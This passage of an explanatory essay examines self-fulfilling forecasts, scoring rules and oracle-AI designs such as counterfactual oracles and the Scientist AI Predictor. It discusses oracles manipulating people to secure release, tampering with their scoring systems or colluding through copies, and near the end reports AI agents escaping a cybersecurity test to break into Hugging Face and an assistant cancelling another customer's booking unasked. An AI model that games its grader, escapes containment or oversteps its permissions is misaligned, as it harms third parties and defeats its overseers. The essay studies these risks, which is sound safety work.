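A principal with only one forecaster can't rely on rivals or on a market of small traders to restore honesty, but she can change what the score rewards. The expected Brier loss is the sum of two terms, one for error and one for unpredictability:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

A forecaster can profit from influence only through the second term. If the principal charged the analyst from the earlier example for the error alone, the analyst would pay 0.011 for announcing 85% and nothing for announcing the honest 70%.

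She could also keep the whole Brier score but apply it only to forecasts that nobody reads. An unread forecast can't change the event, so the classical guarantee of honesty applies.

### Charging for the error alone

However strongly the forecast influences the event, the squared error is never below zero and equals zero only at a fixed point. Theorem 5 of Boeken and colleagues extends this to the divergence of any strictly proper rule and to conditional forecasts, assuming a correct forecast exists. In the Covid example with a threshold at 50%, no single forecast is correct. A forecaster charged for the error would announce just over 50%, because being 25 points too high costs less than being 30 points too low.

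The principal doesn't know f(p), so she has to estimate the squared error from outcomes. One yes-or-no outcome isn't enough because, for a given forecast, the expected value of any payment based on it is linear in the true probability, while the squared error is quadratic.

Two outcomes are enough. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, point out that half the squared difference between two independent observations equals the variance on average. For a yes-or-no event, the variance is the unpredictability term. Suppose the analyst announces the same p for two similar companies, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average Brier loss minus this estimate of the variance simplifies to

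(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

The table shows what the analyst would pay if the principal charged this amount. A negative charge is a payment to the analyst.

| Outcome | Charge for announcing 70% | Probability | Charge for announcing 85% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.09 | 49% | 0.0225 | 55.5% |
| One succeeds | −0.21 | 42% | −0.1275 | 38% |
| Both fail | 0.49 | 9% | 0.7225 | 6.5% |
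| Average | 0 | | 0.011 | |

The averages are exactly the squared errors, although the principal never learned the response function.

For n cases with the same forecast, of which a share s succeed, the estimator of Boeken and colleagues is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction allows for luck, since even an honest forecast usually differs from the observed share. Suppose the analyst announces 85% for ten companies and seven succeed. Subtracting the correction of 0.0233 from the squared gap of 0.0225 gives an estimated error of −0.0008. Chance alone often produces a gap of 15 points in ten cases, so this sample provides no evidence against the analyst. Over many such samples, the charge for announcing 85% still averages 0.011.

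Any unbiased estimate of the divergence makes correct forecasts optimal, whatever its variance and for any sample size at which it can be calculated (Boeken and colleagues, Corollary 1). This is because the result assumes the forecaster cares only about the average score. A human forecaster might also care about the risk. With ten companies, an honest analyst's charge averages zero but typically varies by about 0.03 from sample to sample, nearly three times the average penalty for announcing 85%.

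Without the correction for luck, the expected charge is the squared error plus 1/n of the unpredictability term, so the analyst again gains some reward for influence. The analyst would do best by announcing about 76.7% with two companies and about 71.2% with ten. Even an uncorrected comparison of forecasts with results therefore removes most of the distortion if it covers enough cases.

Boeken and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data in which an event had a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. They compared correct forecasts with forecasts that were 20 percentage points too high, using 10,000 datasets at each of eleven sample sizes from 2 to 46. The corrected estimator was unbiased. The uncorrected version and inverse-probability weighting with estimated weights were both biased in small samples, but these biases faded as the samples grew. The simulations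 confirm the estimator's statistical properties, but they didn't include a forecaster who could respond to the incentives.

Boeken and colleagues also give an estimator for quantities such as temperatures, based on the energy score, which measures how far the outcomes lie from random draws from the forecast. But the choice of scoring rule is more limited here than usual. The logarithmic score's divergence has no unbiased estimator for a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes, because the average of any such estimate is a polynomial in the true probability and the divergence is not.

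For conditional forecasts, the principal groups the outcomes by the action she took and needs at least two outcomes for each action. Unlike inverse-probability weighting, this doesn't require her to take every action with positive probability. In the example where announcing 40% for both actions earned a better Brier score than honesty, that forecast would now receive a penalty of 0.0225, and the honest forecast would receive none.

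But charging for the error doesn't ensure that the forecaster leads the principal to the better action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster lied only about the better action, which the principal then rejected. The forecaster would now be charged nothing for either that lie or an honest forecast, and so has no reason to steer her towards one action rather than the other.

### Which events allow it

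Charging for the error requires several outcomes under the same forecast, as when a hospital gives hundreds of patients the same risk score. A newspaper predicting a run on a particular bank has only one outcome. The method therefore can't be used for elections, wars or a government's first pandemic unless the principal is willing to treat different events as repetitions of one another.

The outcomes also have to be independent. If two companies depend on the same interest-rate decision, they may always succeed or fail together. Then y₁ equals y₂, and the charge becomes (p − y₁)², the ordinary Brier score, which rewards influence.

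Removing the reward for predictable events also removes the reward for telling cases apart, because both come from the same part of the score. Suppose half of a group of companies have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, whatever the analyst announces. An analyst who studies each company and announces the right figure incurs no penalty for error. An analyst who does no research and announces 70% for all of them also incurs no penalty, because 70% of them succeed. Under the Brier score, the first would expect −0.17 per company and the second −0.21. The principal can catch the second analyst only if she can sort the companies herself, and she may have hired the analyst to do that sorting.

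All fixed points now have the same expected score. Suppose a newspaper gives one forecast for many similar banks, each with the response function of the earlier bank-run example. The newspaper loses nothing on average by announcing 10%, 60% or 90%, but loses about 0.003 by announcing that a run is certain, which would score best under the Brier score. It no longer gains from making runs predictable, but it also has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. Its choice between them must depend on something else, such as where its forecasts started or which headline sells more copies.

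A principal who knows which outcome she prefers can break the tie with a small bonus. If she pays an extra 0.01 for each bank that survives, the newspaper does best by announcing about 9.4%, which makes the chance of a run about 9.8%. The bonus makes the forecast slightly inaccurate, but the low forecast now earns the newspaper more than the high one.

Other motives can break the tie just as easily, especially when the forecaster has a lot of influence. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.9, a forecast of 100% was off by 5 points, which would cost the forecaster only 0.0025. A forecaster with even a slight interest in the event happening would accept that cost.

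### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took a different approach. They were concerned with *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst about such a system, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from its confinement and so give it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

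1. The principal asks about something that a chosen source will later settle, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw hides the answer with a small probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
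5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by persuading or frightening people. Its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer. The answer can't affect this probability, so the response function is flat and a strictly proper score works as it does for weather forecasts.

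Suppose the analyst is a counterfactual oracle whose answer has a 1% chance of being hidden from investors, and the company has a 64% chance of raising its money if investors see no forecast. If the oracle answers 64%, its expected Brier score is −0.2304 when the answer is hidden and −0.0023 overall, because the other 99% of cases score zero. If it answers 85%, those expected scores are −0.2745 and −0.0027. The oracle therefore answers 64%. If investors read that answer, the company's chance rises to 68.2%.

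The random draw has to be beyond the oracle's control. In this example a published answer scores zero and a hidden one scores −0.23 on average, so an oracle that could influence the draw would make sure its answers were published. Adding 1 to every hidden score would make the oracle prefer hidden answers instead.

The oracle also loses very little if it lies for other reasons. Announcing 85% lowers its overall expected score by only 0.0004, so an oracle that cared at all about the company's success might lie. The principal can multiply the hidden scores by 100 to restore the usual penalty for lying, but a human forecaster would then face rare but very large losses.

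### An answer about a different world

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies whose profits, if nobody saw a forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast stayed hidden. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. For a company whose profit would be 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, the network's forecast was 6, and publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company had to be 10.5 to match the resulting profit.

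The answer of 6 is therefore wrong by the standard of honesty used for public forecasts. *Contest*, a 2019 call for safe and useful questions to ask oracles, concedes that the answer may not mean anything real to its readers, because it is about a world they don't live in. A reader who mistakes it for a prediction of what will happen could be badly misled.

When people want a warning, they often want to know what would happen without it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should be self-defeating. In the Covid example, the oracle forecasts an 80% chance of a wave if the government receives no warning and does nothing. The government reads this and orders distancing, which lowers the chance to 25%. No public forecast could have been correct, but the oracle's forecast of what would happen without a warning still gives the government a reason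 to act. However, one warning in a hundred never reaches the government, which leaves the public unprotected.

The principal must decide in advance what to do after an erasure, because her plan determines what the answer is about. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, she asks whether a medical treatment will work, and the answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Contest* applies the same idea to a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

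Other imaginary worlds are harder to use. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider asking about a world in which the oracle doesn't exist. People in that world would want to build one, and its forecasts would then influence events. A world in which no oracle can exist avoids this but may be too different from ours for the answer to be useful. Nobody can observe outcomes in either world, so it's unclear how to train a model to predict them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the world in which the forecast is hidden sometimes occurs, so the oracle can learn from its outcomes.

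*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the erasure happens only in the oracle's planning model. The principal can then read every answer. But she no longer gets outcomes from cases where an answer was really hidden, so the forecasts depend more on how well the planning model describes a world where the answer is hidden.

### Learning from one answer in a hundred

In machine learning terms, the counterfactual oracle is a model that keeps learning from a random sample of the questions it answers. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, treats an erasure as the selection of a question for training, which happens after the model has answered. As Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains, any question may therefore become a training question, so training data don't become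 outdated or differ systematically from the questions people ask.

The drawback is that feedback is rare. With a hiding chance of 1%, a developer that published 500 forecasts a day would get about five scored answers a day. Raising the chance to 10% would provide ten times as much feedback but also hide ten times as many answers. To hide fewer answers, developers could first train the model on questions that are already resolved, and then use hidden answers to keep it up to date.

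Users may also undermine the design without meaning to, by asking again when an answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle would anticipate it and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask anyway, perhaps in different words. The hidden answer would then be scored on an outcome that a nearly identical published answer had influenced, and training would again push the model towards fixed points.

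### When the hidden world is dangerous

Counterfactual oracles can give long answers as well as single probabilities, which creates a further risk. One entry in *Contest* suggested that, after an erasure, the principal should observe events for a week, then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But if a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message instead, and the oracle would accurately predict it and show it to people in the present.

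A hostile AI that arose years from now could influence the present through a chain of predictions, if each message drew on another oracle's prediction of a later message. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an answer about the next N days is hidden, with insurance to cover the lost answers. This breaks the chain but doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within the period covered by a single forecast. However, a hostile AI might have no reason to send such a message, since the message would affect only a world in which the erasure hadn't happened.

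Wei Dai lists a related danger: a hostile AI or government could gain control of the data that determine the oracle's score. Alex Turner, commenting on the same post, objected that the scoring system is a physical machine that a capable oracle might tamper with. Hostile messages are much less of a danger when the answer is a single probability, because it can convey almost no instructions.

### Several oracles at once

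Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't stop people from reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its answer but people read the other's. If the oracles keep adjusting to each other's forecasts, they can settle only at a fixed point.

Suppose two oracles forecast the success of the analyst's company, and separate draws hide each answer 1% of the time. When one oracle's answer is hidden, investors almost always see the other's and respond to it. Each oracle's best answer is therefore f of the other's answer, adjusted slightly for the 1% chance that the other's is hidden too. They settle at about 69.9%, close to the 70% fixed point and well above the 64% that either would have announced alone. With the newspaper's response function, they could settle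 on a high chance of a bank run just as easily as on a low one.

The result is worse if the oracles are copies that expect each other to give the same answer. An evidential oracle would reason that if it gives 85%, its copy will too. When its own answer is hidden, the copy's published answer raises the company's chance to 74.5%, and its expected score is −0.201, compared with −0.210 if both gave 70%. Both copies therefore exaggerate as the lone analyst did, even though each is scored only on a forecast that nobody reads.

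One solution is to use the same random draw for every oracle, so that all their answers are hidden together. Each would then predict what happens when nobody sees any oracle's answer, and both would answer 64%. But rival companies would have to coordinate when they hide answers, and forecasts from people and markets would remain visible.

### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe. Everyone can read the answers, and all of them are scored. The design relies on the assumption that a simple yes or no is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. The reward must depend only on the current question, because otherwise the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

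Two oracles could do the same together. If a question has 1,024 possible answers and people think it is safe to let an oracle choose among only 32, they might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half could be harmless while the combination is dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow a question to be split only if people can check and reward the first answer before asking for the next.

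A short list of allowed forecasts does little to prevent self-fulfilling ones. If the analyst could announce only multiples of 10%, then 80% and 90% would tie for the best Brier score, and both would still beat the honest 70%. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend using the design only for questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, as when investors buy a stock because the oracle said it would rise most.

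## Can a highly capable AI system be used safely as a forecaster?

People may act on an AI forecaster's reports if they trust it, and a highly capable system might choose its reports to influence what they do. Yet researchers originally proposed question-answering systems as a safer way to use AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an *oracle AI*, which affects the world only by answering questions, and Bostrom returned to the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system that acts in pursuit of a goal has reason to resist shutdown and to acquire money and influence, because these help with almost any goal. With an oracle, people take the actions, and they can ignore a bad answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even this narrow design presented considerable challenges.

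*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, summarises the objection that an oracle must have a goal too, because few of the many possible beliefs are correct and any system that arrives at the correct ones must contain a process that selects for them. The system does need such a process. But selecting beliefs by how well they fit evidence already collected gives it no reason to change the world, whereas selecting reports by how well they score after people have read them does.

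### Can a true forecast be arbitrarily bad?

Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give anything from zero to £2,000,000, but first asks you to predict the amount. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either answer.

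The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that each £1 change in the forecast changes the donation by £1. Suppose instead that the donor moves only halfway from the original million towards your forecast and then subtracts £1. The accurate forecast is now £999,998. If the donor moves 99% of the way, it is £999,900, and it falls to zero only if the donor moves 99.9999% of the way. When the donor moves a fraction L of the way, the £1 is multiplied by 1/(1 − L), the same factor that earlier linked a forecast's error to its distance from the fixed point. In this kind of example, an accurate forecast can therefore be far from what would have happened without it only if people follow the forecast almost completely.

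Armstrong also doubts that real donors behave like this, and notes that self-fulfilling forecasts in politics tend to occur where events could have gone either way. He worries more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks a capable AI system for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes that the AI has predicted some disaster and closes the company, which makes the answer true. If the answer is £10 million, the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much and cancels the rest to put everything into it. In another version, the answer is £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as letters of the alphabet, and the owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that sum.

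These stories assume a forecaster that can work out in detail how one reader will interpret a number. Rounding the profit forecast to the nearest million would remove the hidden message but would not prevent the forecast of zero. Armstrong thinks a simple predictor would be unlikely to find such answers, but fears that a system could gradually learn to manipulate people by practising on ordinary forecasts that change behaviour a little.

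Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a fictional story about a machine that predicts whatever its users ask, and people's growing suspicion that it will learn to make its predictions come true. A story can't show that this would happen, but simulations by Krueger and colleagues show that some training methods can produce such behaviour. In his reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell asked whether the machine's model of the world would treat the machine itself as special. The model might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, whose forecasts move markets, without connecting that object to the answer the machine is about to give. Such a machine would resemble the forecaster in the simultaneous version of the oracle game, who has no reason to look for the most profitable fixed point. But nobody has shown that a capable system would fail to make the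 connection.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a model trained on past stock prices and news, whose users trade on its forecasts and whose forecasts take this into account. A forecast that a stock will fall could lead them to sell and so cause the fall. Refusing to carry out any plan with a catastrophic forecast would not ensure that only good forecasts come true. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a forecast would only have to *look* good to pass this test, which creates an incentive for the model to find predictable futures that appeal to the people reading about them. Some forecasts that look bad would also come true anyway. If a bank run is forecast, for example, each depositor has good reason to withdraw, although all of them would prefer that nobody did.

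One step in this argument, that a proper score favours some true forecasts over others, is a theorem. Hubinger and colleagues have to assume the other step, that the model compares possible reports by their expected scores. As the gradient results showed, ordinary supervised training doesn't reward that comparison. Rubi and Johannes add that a forecaster needn't reach a fixed point to be dangerous, since even a failed attempt to make the world more predictable can do damage.

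### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed attempt to design such a forecaster is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that companies train today's assistants to please, which teaches them to care about the effects of their own outputs. Scientist AI instead has three parts:

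- The *Predictor* estimates probabilities and does nothing else.
- The *scaffold* is ordinary program code that puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to publish.
- The *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate whether publishing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of records to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the evidence. They would first rewrite the records to separate facts from claims. If a company has called its product safe, the developers would record as fact only that the company said so on a certain date, leaving the Predictor to assess whether the product is safe. The rewriting is meant to keep the Predictor from adopting the goals and biases of the people whose words it learns from.

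The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not favour a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. Developers must not reward the Predictor for live results or choose between saved versions of it by their accuracy after release, but they may record what happened after a forecast and include it in the data for a later training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because the requirement only stops training from favouring it for those effects.

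Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. Some ways of relabelling possible futures leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answers after such a relabelling, so it can't favour one of two futures that differ only in their labels. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property.

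In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the announced probability if that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster who wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, without lying. Consequence-invariance rules this out. Up and down are symmetric in this example, so a Predictor that announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5, where that forecast makes the number more likely to move away from 10.

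This protection has gaps. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The mirror symmetry also permits a Predictor that announces 75% when the number is above zero and 25% when it is below. That Predictor drives the number away from zero, and its expected Brier score for each of these forecasts is −0.1875, compared with −0.25 for announcing 50%. Since the Brier score treats up and down alike, the symmetry doesn't remove the reward for predictability that has caused most of the problems so far. The example therefore relies on the simpler rule against training on live results. Bengio and colleagues leave the relationship between that rule and the formal definition for future work.

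### How the scaffold chooses a forecast

The Predictor learns to answer questions of the form "What is the chance of this event if we publish the forecast q?" Its answers estimate the response function f. The scaffold can then search for a fixed point, a q that equals the Predictor's answer for that q. In most of the earlier schemes, one forecaster both knew f and chose the report. Here the Predictor estimates f, and the scaffold, a program that people can inspect, chooses the report.

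For the newspaper's bank-run forecast, the scaffold would find fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose among them by "explicit, audited criteria", such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run, the scaffold would publish 10%.

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. In the Covid example, that forecast is just above 50%, which happens to protect the public by triggering distancing. But if the chance of a wave without distancing were 70% instead of 80%, a forecast of exactly 50% would have the smaller mismatch, and publishing it would leave the public unprotected. A scaffold that also accounted for harm could publish nothing, or give a separate forecast for each policy.

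As a final check, the guardrail compares the chance of harm if the forecast is published with the chance if it is withheld. It measures the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a run is 12% if the newspaper publishes nothing, and the guardrail blocks any forecast that raises the log-odds by 0.5 or more, which here means raising the chance to about 18%. The 10% forecast lowers the risk and passes. The guardrail would block the 60% forecast, which raises the log-odds by 2.4, and the 90% forecast, which raises them by 4.2. This comparison assumes that withholding the forecast is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis when it isn't, for example when a health service would fail to warn the public without the forecast.

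The same parts could supervise an AI agent. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system installs the patch only if these estimates meet limits set in advance, so the forecast can determine whether the action happens. If developers trained the Predictor on the results of approved patches, they would recreate the incentive in Othman and Sandholm's example to misstate the risks of actions that nobody then tests.

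### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if publishing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

When all randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000.

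The proof only multiplies the two limits and adds up the groups. The argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They reason that C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

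Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that errors need not be independent. Suppose that 1% of Predictors underestimate how flattery affects lonely people, and that this one misconception causes all 10,000 errors. The chance that a Predictor makes all 10,000 errors is then 1%. No one can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but such a search can only show that R is large, not that it is small.

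Beyond the theorem, the wider safety argument assumes that a perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because many forecasts that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. An honest Predictor's forecasts also reflect only what its data support, so they can miss a hazard that doesn't show up in the data.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the theorem's scope: mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, attacks through misleading questions, agents built around the Predictor, and several Predictors that influence one another. Counterfactual oracles showed why the last exclusion matters, since two of them could settle on a self-fulfilling forecast together.

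The most important limit for public forecasting is that the argument for a small R concerns harms that take many errors or very large ones. A single accurate forecast of 90% can start a bank run. The scaffold's rule and the guardrail protect against that, but they are only as good as the Predictor's estimate of how depositors will react. The design is also still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished method for rewriting the records and report no trained Predictor.

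### Can anyone check what the Predictor believes?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Its example is an AI system trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. The engineer is right about all the code used in training but would miss subtle faults in other code. The system might learn to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Either way it would score perfectly in training, because the two answers differ only on code that the engineer would misjudge.

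Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce a dishonest one, even when all the training feedback is correct. They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest system.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, so ideal training would favor one of the two habits over the other. But the Predictor also has to interpret "this code is correct" as a claim about the code rather than about what people would say of it. They expect it to do so because one fact about the world explains many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. They list this expectation among the assumptions that still need testing.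 They also want the Predictor to state its reasoning in ordinary language so people can inspect it, but they accept that a network might contain beliefs that don't appear in its stated reasoning.

The Predictor's ordinary forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but the scaffold also relies on answers that can't be checked this way. If it publishes a forecast of 10% instead of 90%, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had published 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unknown how far lessons from these situations would apply to a real banking panic.

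### Who should choose between true forecasts?

When several different forecasts would each come true if made, someone or something has to choose one. In the newspaper's case, that choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

| What decides | Forecast of a run | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point of repeated correction | 10% or 90% | 10% or 90% |
| The Brier score, among true forecasts | 10% and 90% tie | 10% or 90% |
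| The Brier score, among all forecasts | 100% | 94.6% |
| A rule to prefer the lower risk of a run | 10% | 10% |
| A joint decision by the depositors | Presumably 10% | 10% |

When training only corrects errors, chance decides which forecast the system settles on, and nobody optimises that choice. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage. But if the newspaper's first forecast were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100%, its final forecast would be 10% three times in five and 90% otherwise, so the average chance of a run would be 42%. Real starting points are also not random. A model trained on data from a financial crisis would probably start high, so it would tend to forecast panics when banks are weakest.

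The score is a worse guide because it rewards predictability, which has no reliable connection to anyone's welfare, and because it also rewards forecasts that aren't true.

The principal has much less to specify under an explicit rule than if she rewarded the forecaster according to her utility. She only has to rank a few candidate forecasts, and can say in advance that she prefers fewer bank runs. But the rule gives power to whoever writes it. Suppose that forecasts of 40% and 60% for a president's re-election would each be accurate if published. A government that counted its own defeat as a harm could instruct the scaffold to publish 60%, and every forecast would still pass a test of accuracy.

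The people affected have the best claim to choose between the forecasts, but they can't do it just by reacting to one. Depositors who all prefer the 10% outcome may still run on the bank because each fears being last in the queue. The people affected would have to agree on a rule beforehand, perhaps through a legislature or a regulator. In an election or a stock market, they would disagree about which outcome is better, so no choice would be neutral.

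For harms that almost everyone wants to avoid, the best option therefore seems to be a published rule for selecting forecasts, settled before anyone knows which ones it will select. For contested outcomes, it would be better to withhold a single forecast and explain that the result depends on what people expect. Explaining this may also influence people, but without deciding the outcome for them.

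### How near is the problem?

The AI forecasters described earlier mostly trained on questions whose answers already existed. FutureWorld forecasts live events, but it stores its forecasts until the outcomes are known. Forecasts that nobody acts on don't influence what happens, however accurate they are.

Even when its forecasts are published, a model may gain little by exaggerating them. In the example of the analyst's company, 70% is the only true forecast. With a strength of influence of 0.3, announcing 85% instead improved the expected Brier score by 0.009. If the strength were 0.01, the best-scoring forecast would be about 70.2%, and the improvement would be only 0.000004. A developer comparing the live scores of honest and exaggerated forecasts would need about 6,000 of each to notice the first advantage and about 16 billion of each to notice the second. At FutureWorld's rate of 500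 forecasts a day, that would take 24 days for the first and more than 170,000 years for the second. A model is therefore unlikely to discover weak influence through trial and error in training. But a model that can reason about its readers doesn't need trial and error, and a few forecasts, such as a trusted warning about a bank, could have far more influence than the average.

A more immediate concern is that AI systems increasingly have ways to act. Lu and Bengio review an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, and about 1,200 shared information in over 70,000 messages and files. The agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers. They wrongly believed that the automated grader, which checked only the answers, would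 reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could make their results look legitimate.

These agents weren't forecasters, and the test was unusual. But Lu and Bengio also describe a personal assistant in ordinary use, whose owner asked whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. Without being told to, it cancelled another customer's reservation, then couldn't restore it. An AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts and has similar tools could change an outcome directly, even if no one read its forecast.
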